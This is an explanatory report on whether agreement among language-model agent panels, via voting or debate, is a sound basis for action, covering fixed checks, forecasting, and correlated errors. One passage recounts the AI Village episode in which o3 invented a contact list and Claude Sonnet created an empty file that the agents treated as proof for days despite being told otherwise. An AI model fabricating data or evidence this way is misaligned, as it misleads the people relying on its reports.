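# Whether Agreement Among Language-Model Agents Is a Sound Basis for Action

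## Panels of agents, votes, discussion and fixed checks

A large language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, and some of those answers are wrong. Some developers therefore put the same case to several models, or several copies of one model, and act on the answer that most or all of them give, sometimes after letting them read each other's answers. The action may be issuing a refund, changing a database or shutting down network equipment. Ordinary program code usually runs between the agreed answer and the action.

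### Agents and tools

A language-model agent consists of a language model and the software that lets it work on a task in steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a risk framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, describes these steps as a loop. The model plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and starts again. The surrounding software, which the framework calls the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back to it. The framework uses the word "agent" only for systems with this loop. Research on voting and debate uses the word more loosely. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) surveys systems in which every agent is a language model that answers questions, and only some agents have tools.

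A tool is an operation that the model may request, such as a database query or an email. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who use Claude, explains that the developer lists the available operations and the form each request must take. The model writes a request in that form, a separate program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. The documentation states, "The model never runs anything on its own." A developer can therefore place a check between the request and its execution. But for a few tools, including web search, Anthropic's own servers run the operation, and the developer's program normally receives notice of it only afterwards.

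### One case through a panel

Suppose a router in a data centre begins to lose traffic. Three agents receive the same alarm and measurements, and each must choose whether to restart the router, take it out of service, or leave it alone until an engineer has looked at it. Agents that judge the same case form a panel, whether they are copies of one model or different models. Each agent first casts an independent vote, meaning that it answers before seeing any other agent's answer. Two agents blame a failing part and vote to take the router out of service. The third notices that the losses began minutes after someone changed the settings of a neighbouring router, and votes to leave this one alone.

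A discussion may follow, in which the agents read each other's answers or reasons over one or more rounds and may revise their own. Researchers also call this debate, deliberation or consultation. The first two agents may recognise that the third has found the real cause and change their votes, or the third may give way only because it is outnumbered. Either way the discussion ends three to nil, and an observer cannot tell from the agreement alone which of the two happened.

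The system then merges the votes by a rule its designer chose beforehand. Tillmann finds three rules in common use: the system takes the majority's answer, a separate judge agent decides, or the panel has to reach consensus. Papers do not always distinguish majority from consensus, and the difference matters a good deal when an action depends on it. Consensus means that all agents on the panel give the same answer, while two out of three is a majority. Tillmann's definition of consensus is a little weaker, requiring only that no agent disagrees, so a silent agent counts as consenting. In the router case, a majority rule applied to the first votes would take the device out of service at once. A consensus rule would hold the action back and, if the agents never agreed, could pass the case to a person, which is known as deferral.

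Suppose the panel decides to take the router out of service. It sends a structured request that names the operation and the device. Before the software acts on the request, a program checks whether a second router can carry the traffic and whether other repairs are under way nearby. This program is a fixed check, which engineers also call a deterministic gate. It is ordinary code that allows or blocks a proposed action by a stated rule and gives the same result for the same input. If the request passes, the software carries it out.

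Malik (2026), who works in Microsoft's Azure networking group, describes a working system of roughly this kind in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*. The system runs in the production network of a large cloud provider. Four agents divide up each incident: one classifies it, one draws up a repair plan, one executes the plan and one verifies the result. Critical decisions require agreement among a panel, which consists of several independent runs of a model rather than these four agents. Every model-produced plan must then pass fixed checks before execution. One group of checks estimates the "blast radius" of an action, meaning the services and customers that would suffer if it went wrong. The checks also test whether there is enough spare equipment to absorb the loss of the device, and whether other operations could make matters worse. If an action exceeds a set limit, the system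 blocks it and hands the incident to human operators. If the device fails its health tests after a repair, the system restores the earlier state.

Malik gives little detail about the agreement step, and does not state the number of runs, explain what happens when they differ, or mention a round of discussion. Malik calls the step "multi-model consensus", though the description would also fit several runs of a single model.

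Malik's self-reported safety results include a resolution rate above 90 per cent for well-understood kinds of failure, no critical incidents, and needless repairs in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, none of which had an effect that customers could see. No figure separates the effect of the agreement step from the effects of the checks and rollbacks, so the deployment is evidence for the whole arrangement but hardly any for agreement alone. Every plan had to pass the checks, including the plans for needless repairs. The checks could limit the damage a repair might do, but apparently they could not detect that it was unnecessary.

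### Two kinds of safeguard

A fixed check can be very short. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a service from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, that keeps such checks outside the agents' own code and applies them to each request before it reaches a tool. *Understanding Cedar policies*, also from AWS, gives a sample rule that allows a refund only if the user's name is John and the amount is below $500. Because the rule tests only the name and the amount, the service would refuse a $600 refund however good the agent's reasons were, and would allow a $400 refund to John for goods that never existed.

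AWS also supports rules that depend on what has already happened in a session, such as requiring that someone approve a transfer before the agent makes it. Other rules use a score from a separate component, such as an estimate of whether a text is an attempt to manipulate the agent. The rule itself is still fixed, but its result can be no better than the estimate.

*Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sets out this dependence formally. Its gate allows an action only if every possible value of the missing facts would lead to that action. The proof that the gate is sound assumes, among other things, a fixed policy, a complete list of possible values and correct labels on the facts that count as known. If a panel labels a guess as a known fact, the gate can allow the wrong action even if the proof is valid.

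Within these limits, fixed checks are useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) examines agents whose tools will make a change even if company policy forbids it, and give no error message. It adds checks that compare each proposed change with the written policy before the change is made. In simulated airline customer service, four such checks raised the success rate of gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Almost all of the gain came from the one that tested whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. The paper does not claim that such checks solve agent safety in general. A check can stop a forbidden action, but the agent may still fail to find a permitted way to finish the task.

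Deciding whether John's goods arrived broken, or which router is at fault, requires reading and weighing the evidence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) surrounds a reviewing model with five layers of fixed checks, but keeps the model because semantic review catches faults that mechanical checks miss. The paper has no mechanical remedy for three of the failures it catalogues. A panel can do this kind of reading, but unlike fixed checks, its agents respond to reasons and so can be swayed by bad ones, whether those come from a forged document, an insistent customer or another agent on the panel.

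### From repeated samples to debate

Voting came before discussion. In early 2022, a standard way to make a model solve a word problem was to have it write out its reasoning once and take the answer at the end. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) instead had one model write out many lines of reasoning (forty in the main experiments), with some randomness in the wording, and took the most common answer.

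One of their examples asks how far apart a cyclist's two stops are on a 60-mile trip, if the first is after 20 miles and the second is 15 miles before the end. Google's model PaLM-540B, in its single most likely line of reasoning, subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two of its sampled solutions reached the correct answer of 25, one by subtracting both distances from 60 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20. Wang and colleagues hypothesised that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, reach the same answer more often than faulty ones do. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, voting among sampled solutions raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its solution did not improve accuracy further.

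In the same experiments, answers backed by a larger share of the samples tended to be more accurate, which gave an early reason to treat agreement as a signal. Wang and colleagues proposed using this share to estimate the model's uncertainty, so that low agreement can serve as a warning that the model is unsure. Acting on high agreement is a less cautious step, and a correlation on school mathematics is weak support for it when the decision concerns a router or a refund. The method also needs answers that a program can compare and count, which is easy with numbers and harder with repair plans.

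A year later, *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced discussion. Each agent answered alone, then read the other agents' answers and wrote a new one. Most of the experiments used three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, and two rounds. Accuracy rose on mathematical and factual questions. But the paper also describes the agents as "agreeable" and reports a limitation: debates typically converged on a single answer, which the agents affirmed with confidence even when it was wrong. Both papers used models far weaker than the best of late 2026, so their percentages are of historical interest only, but their two procedures are still the basic ones.

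### Two ways agreement misleads

Reid and colleagues use the term "false consensus" for when agents come to agree on a wrong conclusion and reinforce each other's belief in it. They expect this to happen typically in systems that decide by discussion and voting, and they trace it to two causes.

Agents with the same base model, similar training or the same instructions tend to make the same mistakes. If three copies of one model misread a router's measurements in the same way, they will return a unanimous verdict even if they never communicate. Their agreement then gives the designer no more evidence than a single copy's verdict would.

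The other is conformity, in which an agent switches to the majority's answer because it is the majority's. Reid and colleagues link it to how developers train models to be agreeable to users. Conformity among agents reinforces itself, because each agent that switches makes the majority look larger to the rest.

They suggest different remedies for each cause. They recommend mixing models and instructions to counter shared origins. Their remedies for conformity include blind voting, in which each agent answers before seeing the others' answers, and deliberately adding a dissenting agent to the discussion. Blind voting doesn't correct a blind spot shared by three copies of the same model, and a mixed panel can still conform once its members start to read each other's answers.

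The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025 four of its agents, including OpenAI's o3 and two of Anthropic's Claude models, were organising an event when o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Reid and colleagues class this as a gradual drift in shared understanding, not as false consensus, and the agents never took a vote. The episode should still trouble anyone who relies on a mixed panel, because agents from different developers all trusted the same empty file.

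Public examples of this kind matter more because evidence from ordinary business use is scarce. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately building systems of connected agents, and that firms seldom publish the failures they discover internally.

In the router case, a fixed check can limit the damage from a wrong verdict, but it cannot make the verdict right. The system relies on the panel for that, so its designer has to know when agreement makes an action safe enough to take. The confidence needed depends on the action. Restarting a router that has a healthy spare requires far less confidence than erasing the settings of the only router on the line.

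## Deciding whether the question is one that agreement can settle

A panel of agents deciding what to do about a failing router faces several questions at once. One is which part is at fault, and an engineer could find the true answer by testing the part. Another is how much traffic the neighbouring router will have to carry tonight, which also has a true answer, but nobody can know it yet. A third is whether the software may take a router out of service without an engineer's approval. That depends on what the operator has decided, and agreement among three agents does not change it. Published experiments on agreement seem to contradict each other, largely because they ask models different kinds of question.

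### Choosing among worked solutions

The best evidence for relying on agreement comes from mathematics. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one strong model, Qwen3-235B, write 12 candidate solutions to each problem. Three models from other developers (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) then each solved the problem once, without seeing the candidates or each other's work. A program gave each candidate one point for every one of these three models that reached the same final answer, and selected the candidate with the most points. Qwen's own answers counted only in a tie, when the program chose the answer that was most common among the 12 candidates.

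Liu compared this with two other ways of choosing from the same 12 candidates. Self-consistency takes the most common answer. With a single-model verifier, Qwen scored each of its own solutions from 0 to 10, and the highest score won. The table gives the percentage of problems each method got right. Its last column shows how often at least one of the 12 candidates was correct, which is the upper limit for any method of choosing.

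| Problem set | Problems | Self-consistency | Single-model verifier | Panel | Any candidate correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school competition) | 30 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 674 | 65.4 | 62.2 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 198 | 33.3 | 26.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |
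| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 1,000 | 43.8 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 48.9 |

On AIME 2024, the panel picked a correct solution whenever the candidates included one. Its 20-point gain over self-consistency amounts to only six problems, but Liu got the same gain when DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the candidates. The panel also gained 7 points on OlympiadBench, which is a much larger set. A panel of stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8, did about as well as the original.

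On GPQA, the panel's gain over self-consistency was too small to be statistically significant with Qwen's candidates, but it was larger and significant with DeepSeek's. Qwen had produced a correct candidate for 105 of the 198 questions, and the panel picked one for only 71. On the other 34, someone able to test the candidates could have found a correct answer that agreement missed.

Liu's figures on unanimity are more useful for deciding whether to act than results on choosing the best of 12 solutions. When all four models answered directly, they were unanimous on 85 per cent of the MATH-500 problems, and 99.5 per cent of those unanimous answers were right. On GPQA they were unanimous on only 13 per cent of questions, and 76.9 per cent of those answers were right. On MMLU-Pro they were unanimous on nearly half, and 70.2 per cent were right. A system that acted on every unanimous answer from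 these models would therefore have made about one mistake in 200 actions on MATH-500 and three in ten on MMLU-Pro.

Liu looked at all six cases of wrong consensus on GPQA. Two turned out to be grading errors, which would raise the unanimous panel's record from 20 right out of 26 to 22. In the other four, all the models had made the same conventional choice or assumption. The correct answer to one question, for instance, was an enthalpy per gram, but all four models gave it per mole, as textbooks usually do. Adding a fifth model that had learned the same convention would have made the panel look more certain without correcting the error.

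Agreement was also informative about computer code, where Liu counted two programs as agreeing if they produced identical outputs on the same inputs. When all four models' programs agreed, they passed the held-out tests 95.2 per cent of the time, against 52.9 per cent when the panel split. However, the panel split in only 17 cases, and overall it was slightly less accurate than its best single member. Liu acknowledges that, in general, a vote does not beat the strongest model when the models differ greatly in strength.

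### Polling models on yes-or-no questions

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. The study tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on four sets of yes-or-no or true-or-false questions: 100 on whether a described situation makes sense (Com2Sense), 100 on facts (BoolQ), 35 expert questions from the test Humanity's Last Exam, and 100 on events that happened after the models' training data ended. Each model answered every question 25 times, giving 125 votes per question. The main prompt asked for only "YES" or "NO".

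The team tried five ways of turning these votes into an answer:

- the majority's answer;
- the answer given with the highest stated confidence;
- a vote weighted by stated confidence;
- a vote weighted by how popular each model expected its answer to be;
- the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that got more votes than the models had predicted.

The paper illustrates the last rule with an example from research on human crowds. Suppose 80 per cent of people wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect almost everyone to agree. The other 20 per cent know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also expect most people to say Philadelphia. On average, the crowd predicts that 92 per cent will vote for Philadelphia. Only 80 per cent do, so the rule picks Harrisburg, the minority's correct answer. The rule can work only if some voters know the truth and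 also know that most others do not.

None of the five rules consistently beat a single answer from a single model. On the factual questions, voting among a model's own samples raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 74.0 to 79.9 per cent but left Qwen3-235B's at 69.9. On the future events, every method did about as well as chance. On the expert questions, the individual models were right only 10 to 28 per cent of the time, far below chance, so something about those questions led them to the wrong answer. The opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80 per cent of the time there but no better than chance on the other sets, so a designer could not know in advance whether to choose the surprisingly popular answer or its opposite.

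Repeated voting amplifies a model's tendency to be right or wrong on a question, so more votes can make the result worse. Suppose a model answers a particular yes-or-no question correctly 40 per cent of the time. If its samples are independent, the majority of 25 will be right only about 15 per cent of the time. If the model is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 85 per cent of the time.

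The most dramatic result deserves some caution. On Com2Sense, single answers from gpt-oss-20b were right 62.5 per cent of the time, but its majority vote was right on only 38.9 per cent of questions. For both figures to hold, an average of at least 39 per cent of its samples must have been right on the questions the majority got wrong. Votes that close should often change sides on a second run. Yet changing the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, flipped the majority answer in only 1.5 per cent of Com2Sense cases across the models. The two findings are hard to reconcile, and the paper does not explain them.

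Using the models' stated confidence did not make the vote reliable. Models were often confident and wrong on the hard questions, and their confidence correlated with agreement almost as closely as with accuracy. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute this partly to training that rewards agreeable, typical-sounding answers. If a model is more confident when its answer is the usual one, weighting votes by confidence gives extra weight to answers that are already popular.

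The models were much better at predicting how other models would vote than at judging whether an answer was correct. Their developers trained them on overlapping text with similar aims, so a model can predict the others' votes fairly well from its own leaning, even if it knows nothing about the subject. The team also gave the models 10,000 strings of random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, but the choices of some pairs of models had correlations as high as 0.35, so some agreement between models evidently doesn't depend on knowledge.

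### Whether agreement needs a verifier

In mathematics, agreement was evidence that an answer was correct, even without a verifier. Liu used the answer key to score the methods, but no program tested any solution before the panel chose one. Wang and colleagues' self-consistency method also just counted answers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues explain the contrast with mathematics by saying that voting works there because an external verifier can throw out wrong answers, which does not fit these experiments.

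A verifier is more powerful than a vote because it needs only one correct candidate, however unpopular. The 34 missed GPQA questions show how large this advantage can be. But even if a question is easy to check in principle, no one may have checked it yet. Until someone does, whether agreement is informative depends on other factors.

Whether agreement can settle a question depends partly on how many different wrong answers are available. The answer to a competition problem is usually a number, so there are many possible wrong answers. If three of ten votes go to the right number and the other seven are scattered across different wrong ones, the right number wins. On a yes-or-no question, all seven would go to the same wrong answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe yes-or-no questions as the most favourable case for polling. Votes on these questions are certainly the easiest to count,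 but the format rules out the scattering that helped Liu's panel. The amount of scattering also varied in Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' mathematics data, where the most common wrong answer made up 65 to 87 per cent of wrong responses on MATH and 20 to 63 per cent on AIME.

The two papers also collected answers differently. Liu's models wrote out numbered steps, while Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked for one word. Working through a problem may give a model more chance to move away from its first answer, though neither paper tests whether this explains the difference in results. Most of the 125 votes that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues counted were repeats from the same five models, whereas Liu's panel took one vote from each model. The two papers largely agree about repeats. Liu found that self-consistency on AIME 2024 stopped improving after about eight samples, and that 32 samples from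 one model reached 43.3 per cent, while one answer from each of four models reached 70.0 per cent.

They also used agreement for different purposes. Liu's main experiment used it to choose a solution, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether it made answers more truthful than a single sample. Anyone who wants to act on agreement needs it for a third purpose, to tell trustworthy answers from the rest. In Liu's AIME 2024 tests, panels of different models chose more accurately than repeated runs of one model, but the level of agreement among the repeated runs was better at separating right decisions from wrong ones.

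The results hardly conflict where the tasks are most alike. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with up to ten options per question, Liu's panel gained only 2.4 points over self-consistency, and all four models chose the same wrong option on 143 of 1,000 questions. The claim that aggregation helps only with verifiable answers is too broad, but the warning behind it applies to questions on which models share a bias.

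### Estimates and forecasts

Forecasts are a good test of that claim, because nobody can verify them when they are made. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, studied 113 yes-or-no questions about events in 2025. They asked each model for a probability and gave it relevant documents from before the outcome. They then tried every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one. The best combination used four of the models. They chose and scored it on the same 113 questions, which flatters it, but there is a mathematical reason to expect averaging to help. If the forecasts are *p₁* to *p_B*, their average is *p̄*, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, then

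(*p̄* − *y*)² = average of (*p_b* − *y*)² − average of (*p_b* − *p̄*)²

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts, minus a term for how much they differ. If two forecasts for an event are 0.6 and 0.9 and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The combined forecast of 0.75 has a squared error of 0.0625, which is lower than that average but higher than the error of the 0.9 forecast alone. If both forecasts had been 0.6, averaging them would not have reduced the error.

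*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) came closer to the conditions of the polling experiment. Fifteen models gave probabilities without searching the internet, and 94 of the questions concerned outcomes later than any model's training data. Combining the forecasts with weights learned from 160 older questions was more accurate than using any single model or a simple average. So the coin-toss result above does not hold for all model forecasts. But a play-money prediction market remained well ahead of the models, and the improvement depended on checking earlier forecasts against known outcomes, which nobody could yet do for the new ones.

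Averaging can also help with quantities, although it is easy to read too much into studies of it. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, put 960 prompts to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The eight tasks included estimating the cost of rebuilding New York's subway and predicting a company's share price from its history. Each model answered each task 30 times, then ten more times for a mixed pool. On the subway question, the pool's individual answers were off by 109.5 per cent on average, and the average of those answers was off by 72.1 per cent.

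The error of an average can never be larger than the average error of the individual answers. If the truth is 100, guesses of 80 and 130 are off by 25 on average, and their mean of 105 is off by 5. Guesses of 120 and 140 are off by 30 on average, and so is their mean. A smaller error after averaging therefore shows only that some answers were too high and others too low. On one share-price task, averaging Claude's 30 answers brought no improvement because they all missed on the same side. On the subway question, Claude's own average, at 40.7 per cent, was closer than the pool's. The pool's average was closer than all three single-model averages on only three of the eight tasks.

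In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) had three older models estimate weights and prices from photographs. The median of their answers was closer to the truth than 68 per cent of individual guesses. Sampling the models at higher temperatures added no significant benefit.

Averaging relies on differences between the agents' estimates, and the result may be a number that no agent produced. These studies support combining several models' estimates, but they do not show that a figure is right because every model produced it.

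They also suggest that, for some questions, it is better to ask a panel for estimates than for a yes-or-no vote. Suppose the neighbouring router can carry the extra load only if traffic tonight stays below 100 units, and three agents expect 95, 96 and 180. If the designer asks whether the load is safe, they vote yes by two to one, and the designer never sees the estimate of 180. If the designer asks for the numbers instead, the average is about 124, which is over the limit, and someone can find out why one agent expects so much more traffic than the others.

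### What to ask before relying on a vote

A designer should first ask whether anything other than another model can show that the answer is right, and when. If a test is available before the action, such as running the program, looking up the order or measuring the router, the system should use it, and use the panel to suggest what to test. If the answer can be checked only after the action, the check comes too late to prevent a mistake in that case, but it can help show how often the panel's unanimous answers are right on similar cases. Liu suggests that a few hundred cases with known answers are enough to predict a panel's behaviour in a new field. Someone has to arrange to collect those answers. If technicians don't examine the routers that the panel calls faulty before scrapping them, nobody will learn how many were sound.

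Some questions never get a clear answer, such as whether a customer honestly misunderstood the returns policy. When a panel of similarly trained models agrees on such a question, the designer learns how those models interpret the case but has no record of correct answers to judge how reliable that interpretation is.

Another question is whether the popular answer is likely to be a common misconception. The danger is greatest when a case looks familiar but one detail makes the familiar answer wrong. In the router case, models may well agree on the familiar explanation, a failing part, despite the change to the neighbour's settings. A designer can deliberately include such cases in the panel's tests, because a test set of ordinary faults would make the panel look better than it is.

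*Consensus is Not Verification* suggests using the models' skill at predicting each other to flag risky questions and sending those to a search, a tool or a person, but it does not test this. The later conference version, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* (2026), likewise says that agreement may be a useful warning sign that a question needs extra checking. Agreement alone would be a poor warning sign, since it would have flagged 85 per cent of the problems on MATH-500, nearly all of which were answered correctly. It would need to be combined with some other reason to suspect that the agreed answer is wrong.

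Finally, the designer should separate matters of fact from matters of permission. Several agents reading the same photographs may judge better than one whether goods arrived broken, but only the company can decide whether software may refund $600 without a manager's approval. Many requests involve both fact and permission. If the policy allows refunds for goods "damaged in transit" and only the box is wet, the agents can predict how the company would probably interpret its rule. If they all predict the same interpretation, that may be a good reason to propose it to the company, but the refund is unauthorised until someone with the power to interpret the policy accepts it.

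## Choosing the agents and measuring how often they are wrong together

When a panel judges a matter of fact, such as whether a router has a failing part, the value of its agreement depends on how often its agents are wrong about the same case. The argument for trusting agreement goes back to 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group that decides a yes-or-no question by majority. If each member is right more often than not, and their errors are independent, the majority is right more often than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. Errors are independent if knowing that one member is wrong doesn't change the probability that another is.

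### Three agents with independent errors

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and their errors are independent. Multiplying the probabilities gives:

- all three wrong: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001
- exactly two wrong: 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027
- all three right: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

The majority is wrong in 0.001 + 0.027 = 2.8 per cent of cases. The agents are unanimous in 73 per cent of cases, and 0.001 ÷ 0.730 = 0.14 per cent of those answers are wrong, or about one in 730, compared with one in ten for a single agent.

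Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, apply this reasoning to business software. Their system splits a job into small steps, gives each step to several models and takes the most common answer. If each agent is wrong on 5 per cent of steps, a five-agent majority would be wrong on about 0.12 per cent, by the calculation above. They report that using up to 13 agents reduces the error rate to 3.4 per million steps, a standard borrowed from manufacturing. Confirming that rate by testing would take nearly 900,000 labelled steps with no errors.

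The calculation assumes that agents run with different random seeds make independent errors. The paper also gives a formula for correlated errors, in which ρ is the correlation between two agents' errors:

error of the panel ≤ (1 − ρ) × error if independent + ρ × error of one agent

For models from different developers, Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08. With 13 agents the first term is close to zero, and the second is 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004. The formula therefore guarantees only an error rate of at most 0.4 per cent, or 4,000 errors per million, which is more than a thousand times the target. The paper nevertheless gives 0.99 as the highest correlation at which the system can meet the target. This appears to be an algebra error, because solving the formula for 13 agents gives a limit of about 0.00005. The paper does acknowledge that voting cannot correct an error that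 every agent shares.

### Three agents with a shared weakness

Now suppose that all three agents get the same 5 per cent of cases wrong, and that their errors on the remaining cases are independent. The shared errors might come from cases in which someone has changed a neighbouring router's settings and every agent blames a failing part. Each agent is still wrong in 10 per cent of all cases, so it must be wrong in 5 of every 95 remaining cases, or 5.26 per cent.

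- all three wrong: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³ = 0.0501
- all three right: 0.95 × 0.9474³ = 0.8078
- share of unanimous answers that are wrong: 0.0501 ÷ (0.0501 + 0.8078) = 5.8 per cent

A test of each agent on its own could not distinguish this panel from the independent one. Yet its unanimous answers are wrong about forty times as often. More agents with the same weakness do not solve the problem:

| Agents | Majority wrong | Panel unanimous | Unanimous answers that are wrong |
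|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8% | 85.8% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 5.0% | 63.4% | 7.9% |
| 21 | 5.0% | 35.5% | 14.1% |

The majority's error can never fall below 5 per cent, because the majority is always wrong on the cases that every agent gets wrong. More surprisingly, the last column shows that wrong answers make up a growing share of the unanimous ones as agents are added. With 21 agents, a unanimous answer is less reliable than a single agent's. This happens because each additional agent may make a stray error on a case that the others get right, which breaks a correct consensus, while no agent ever dissents on the cases that they all get wrong.

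### Correlation and the effective panel size

The usual measure of shared error is the correlation between two agents' mistakes. Score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. For two agents with the same error rate *p*,

ρ = (share of cases on which both are wrong − *p*²) ÷ (*p*(1 − *p*))

The result is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the agents always fail together. In the panel with the shared weakness, any two agents are both wrong in 5.26 per cent of cases, so ρ = (0.0526 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09 = 0.47.

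The effective panel size converts this correlation into a number of independent votes. If *n* agents' scores each have variance *v* and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The average of *m* independent scores has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Three agents with a correlation ρ of 0.47 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent votes, and adding more such agents cannot raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.1.

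*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were wrong together. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas equally accurate independent voters would have been right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

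The effective size is a good guide to whether another agent is worth paying for. In Kohli's data, the first five models already provided 90 per cent of the effective size of all nine. However, a designer cannot use the effective size to determine how often unanimous answers are wrong, because it describes only how much the agents' average score varies.

### Why correlation cannot reveal the all-wrong rate

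The all-wrong rate is the share of cases on which every agent is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations are not enough to calculate this rate when there are three or more agents. The table shows two imaginary panels of three agents, each answering the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions.

| | Errors shared by all three | Errors shared in pairs |
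|---|---|---|
| Questions each agent gets wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Questions any given pair gets wrong together | 40 | 40 |
| Correlation between any two agents | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Questions with a unanimous answer | 820 | 820 |
| **Questions all three get wrong** | **40** | **0** |
| Questions the majority gets wrong | 40 | 120 |

The two panels match in their agents' accuracy, the correlation between their agents' errors, and how often they are unanimous. But 40 of the 820 unanimous answers are wrong in one panel, and none are wrong in the other. The panel with no wrong unanimous answers has the less accurate majority vote, which is wrong more often than a single agent. A designer therefore has to measure how often the kind of agreement that will trigger the action, unanimous or majority, is wrong.

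The all-wrong rate also limits how accurate any method of choosing among the agents' answers can be. Chen estimates the rate by counting all-wrong cases in a labelled sample and calculating a Clopper–Pearson interval, which gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the count. All 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on the same 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, a rate of 5.2 per cent with an interval from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations had predicted only 2.1 per cent.

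The 5.2 per cent is probably too high. In Liu's jury experiment, a single model made 12 attempts at each of the 500 problems in the same collection and failed every time on only seven. It therefore solved at least ten of the 17 problems at least once, and the most likely explanation is that the grading program rejected some correct answers. Chen had already replaced one program that mis-scored long answers, and warns that the results depend on how a program extracts the answer from the text.

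The all-wrong rate also depends on whether the questions are multiple choice. When Chen gave 52 models 130 graduate science questions with four options each, at least one model got each question right. When 79 of the questions were asked without options, every model tested got the same ten wrong. With 52 models and four options, some model will often guess the right answer, so a low all-wrong rate in a large pool is weak evidence that a panel of three will have one too. Removing an agent from a panel can raise its all-wrong rate but never lower it.

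Agents can all be wrong without agreeing, unless the question has only two possible answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, a 2024 study of 37 models, found 160 questions in the MMLU-Pro test that every model got wrong. On some of these, all 37 chose the same wrong option, but on others their choices were widely spread. In Kohli's experiment, all nine models were wrong on 51 items and unanimous on 29 of them. On the other 22, the models split between the two wrong labels, so a rule requiring consensus would have kept the system from acting.

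### How often models fail together

The largest survey of matching errors is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which used the published answers of 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models on Helm were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

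Models from the same company made matching errors more often, but models from different companies could also make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the Helm questions, and chose the same wrong option on 99.9 per cent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

More accurate models also matched more often when both were wrong, which makes their remaining errors harder to catch by comparing answers. Wrong consensus can still become less common as models improve, because better models are wrong together on fewer questions. If two older models are both wrong on 20 per cent of questions and match on half of those, they reach a wrong consensus on 10 per cent of all questions. If two newer models are both wrong on 4 per cent and match on four-fifths of those, the figure is 3.2 per cent.

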